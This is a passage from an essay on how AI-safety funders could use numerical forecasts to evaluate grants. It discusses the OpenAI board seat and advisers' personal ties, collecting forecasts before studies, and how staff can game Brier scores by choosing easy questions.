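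Numerical forecasts would have been especially useful here because of the personal connections. Christiano and Dario Amodei were advising Open Philanthropy while working at OpenAI, and both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this. Karnofsky had argued in 2016 that refusing advice from friends would exclude some of the people whose judgement he valued most. That may be true, but relying on friends gives outsiders less reason to trust a judgement they can't check.

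The funder could have published the probability that it or someone it trusted would still hold a board seat in 2022, or that the board would overrule the chief executive on a safety question at least once. It could also have named a concrete change in OpenAI's safety work it hoped to bring about by 2020. These forecasts would have shown how much influence the funder thought it was buying and whether it got it, though not what OpenAI would have done without the grant. Much of the information about the seat's effects may also be confidential. One commenter recalled a staff member saying that the seat had led to good changes that non-disclosure agreements prevented her from describing.

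### Asking people who aren't running the study

Funders who score their own predictions could learn from the social sciences. In 2019 the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt proposed in *Science* that researchers routinely collect forecasts of a study's results before anyone knows them. People who read a finding often feel they knew it already, and earlier forecasts show whether they did. Forecasts can also make a study that finds no effect more interesting, if most experts expected an effect.

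DellaVigna and Vivalt later analysed 100 projects from the online platform that grew out of this proposal, 66 of which had results. Forecasters tended to expect larger effects than the studies found, but their average forecast was a fairly good guide to the results. Expertise in a study's field didn't make people more accurate. Funders should therefore expect some optimism even from people with nothing to gain, and needn't limit themselves to forecasters who already work on an agenda.

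Alignment researchers could easily collect forecasts before experiments. Before DeepMind's team compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes, it could have asked fifty researchers which would do better on unfamiliar prompts. Their answers would have tested the later claim that the result was entirely foreseeable. They would also have shown whether the team's own prediction was unusual, and proved that it was made before the result.

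Forecasts are much harder to check for agendas that may take decades. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for lessons in old forecasts about events at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much. The forecasts were often too vague to judge, and the information needed to score precise ones could be hard to find.

### Easy questions

Forecasters judged by a Brier score can improve it by choosing easier questions. Suppose a staff member makes ten difficult forecasts and does no better than chance, scoring 0.25. If they add ten forecasts at 99% for near-certain events, such as the grantee still existing next month, and all ten happen, their average falls to about 0.125. Calibration is even easier to game, since someone who knows that half of a set of events will happen can appear well calibrated by answering 50% every time.

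Choosing easy questions may also explain why long-term forecasts in Prieto's study were, surprisingly, about as accurate as short-term ones. Staff may have avoided distant questions that looked hopeless to predict. About half of the predictions were for two years ahead or less, and only 13% were for four years ahead or more.

Staff who know their forecasts will be scored may also come to prefer grants that are easy to forecast. Karnofsky similarly worried in 2016 that people would avoid good grants because they were hard to explain in public. A test of chatbots has results within months, while someone trying to become less confused about what an agent is may have no measurable results for years. The rule against funding projects without a clear picture of success could exclude the early, strange research that hits-based giving was supposed to protect. A funder can limit the damage by using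 forecasts to learn about its own judgement, without requiring every grant to reach a minimum score.

To prevent gaming, someone other than the grant's supporter should choose some of the questions and mark the answers. Several people should forecast the same questions so that the funder can compare their scores fairly. Asking whether researchers outside an alignment group will use its results in their own work within three years is much more informative than asking whether the group will hire two more researchers. Hiring is easier to score, but a group with a hopeless agenda can also hire people.
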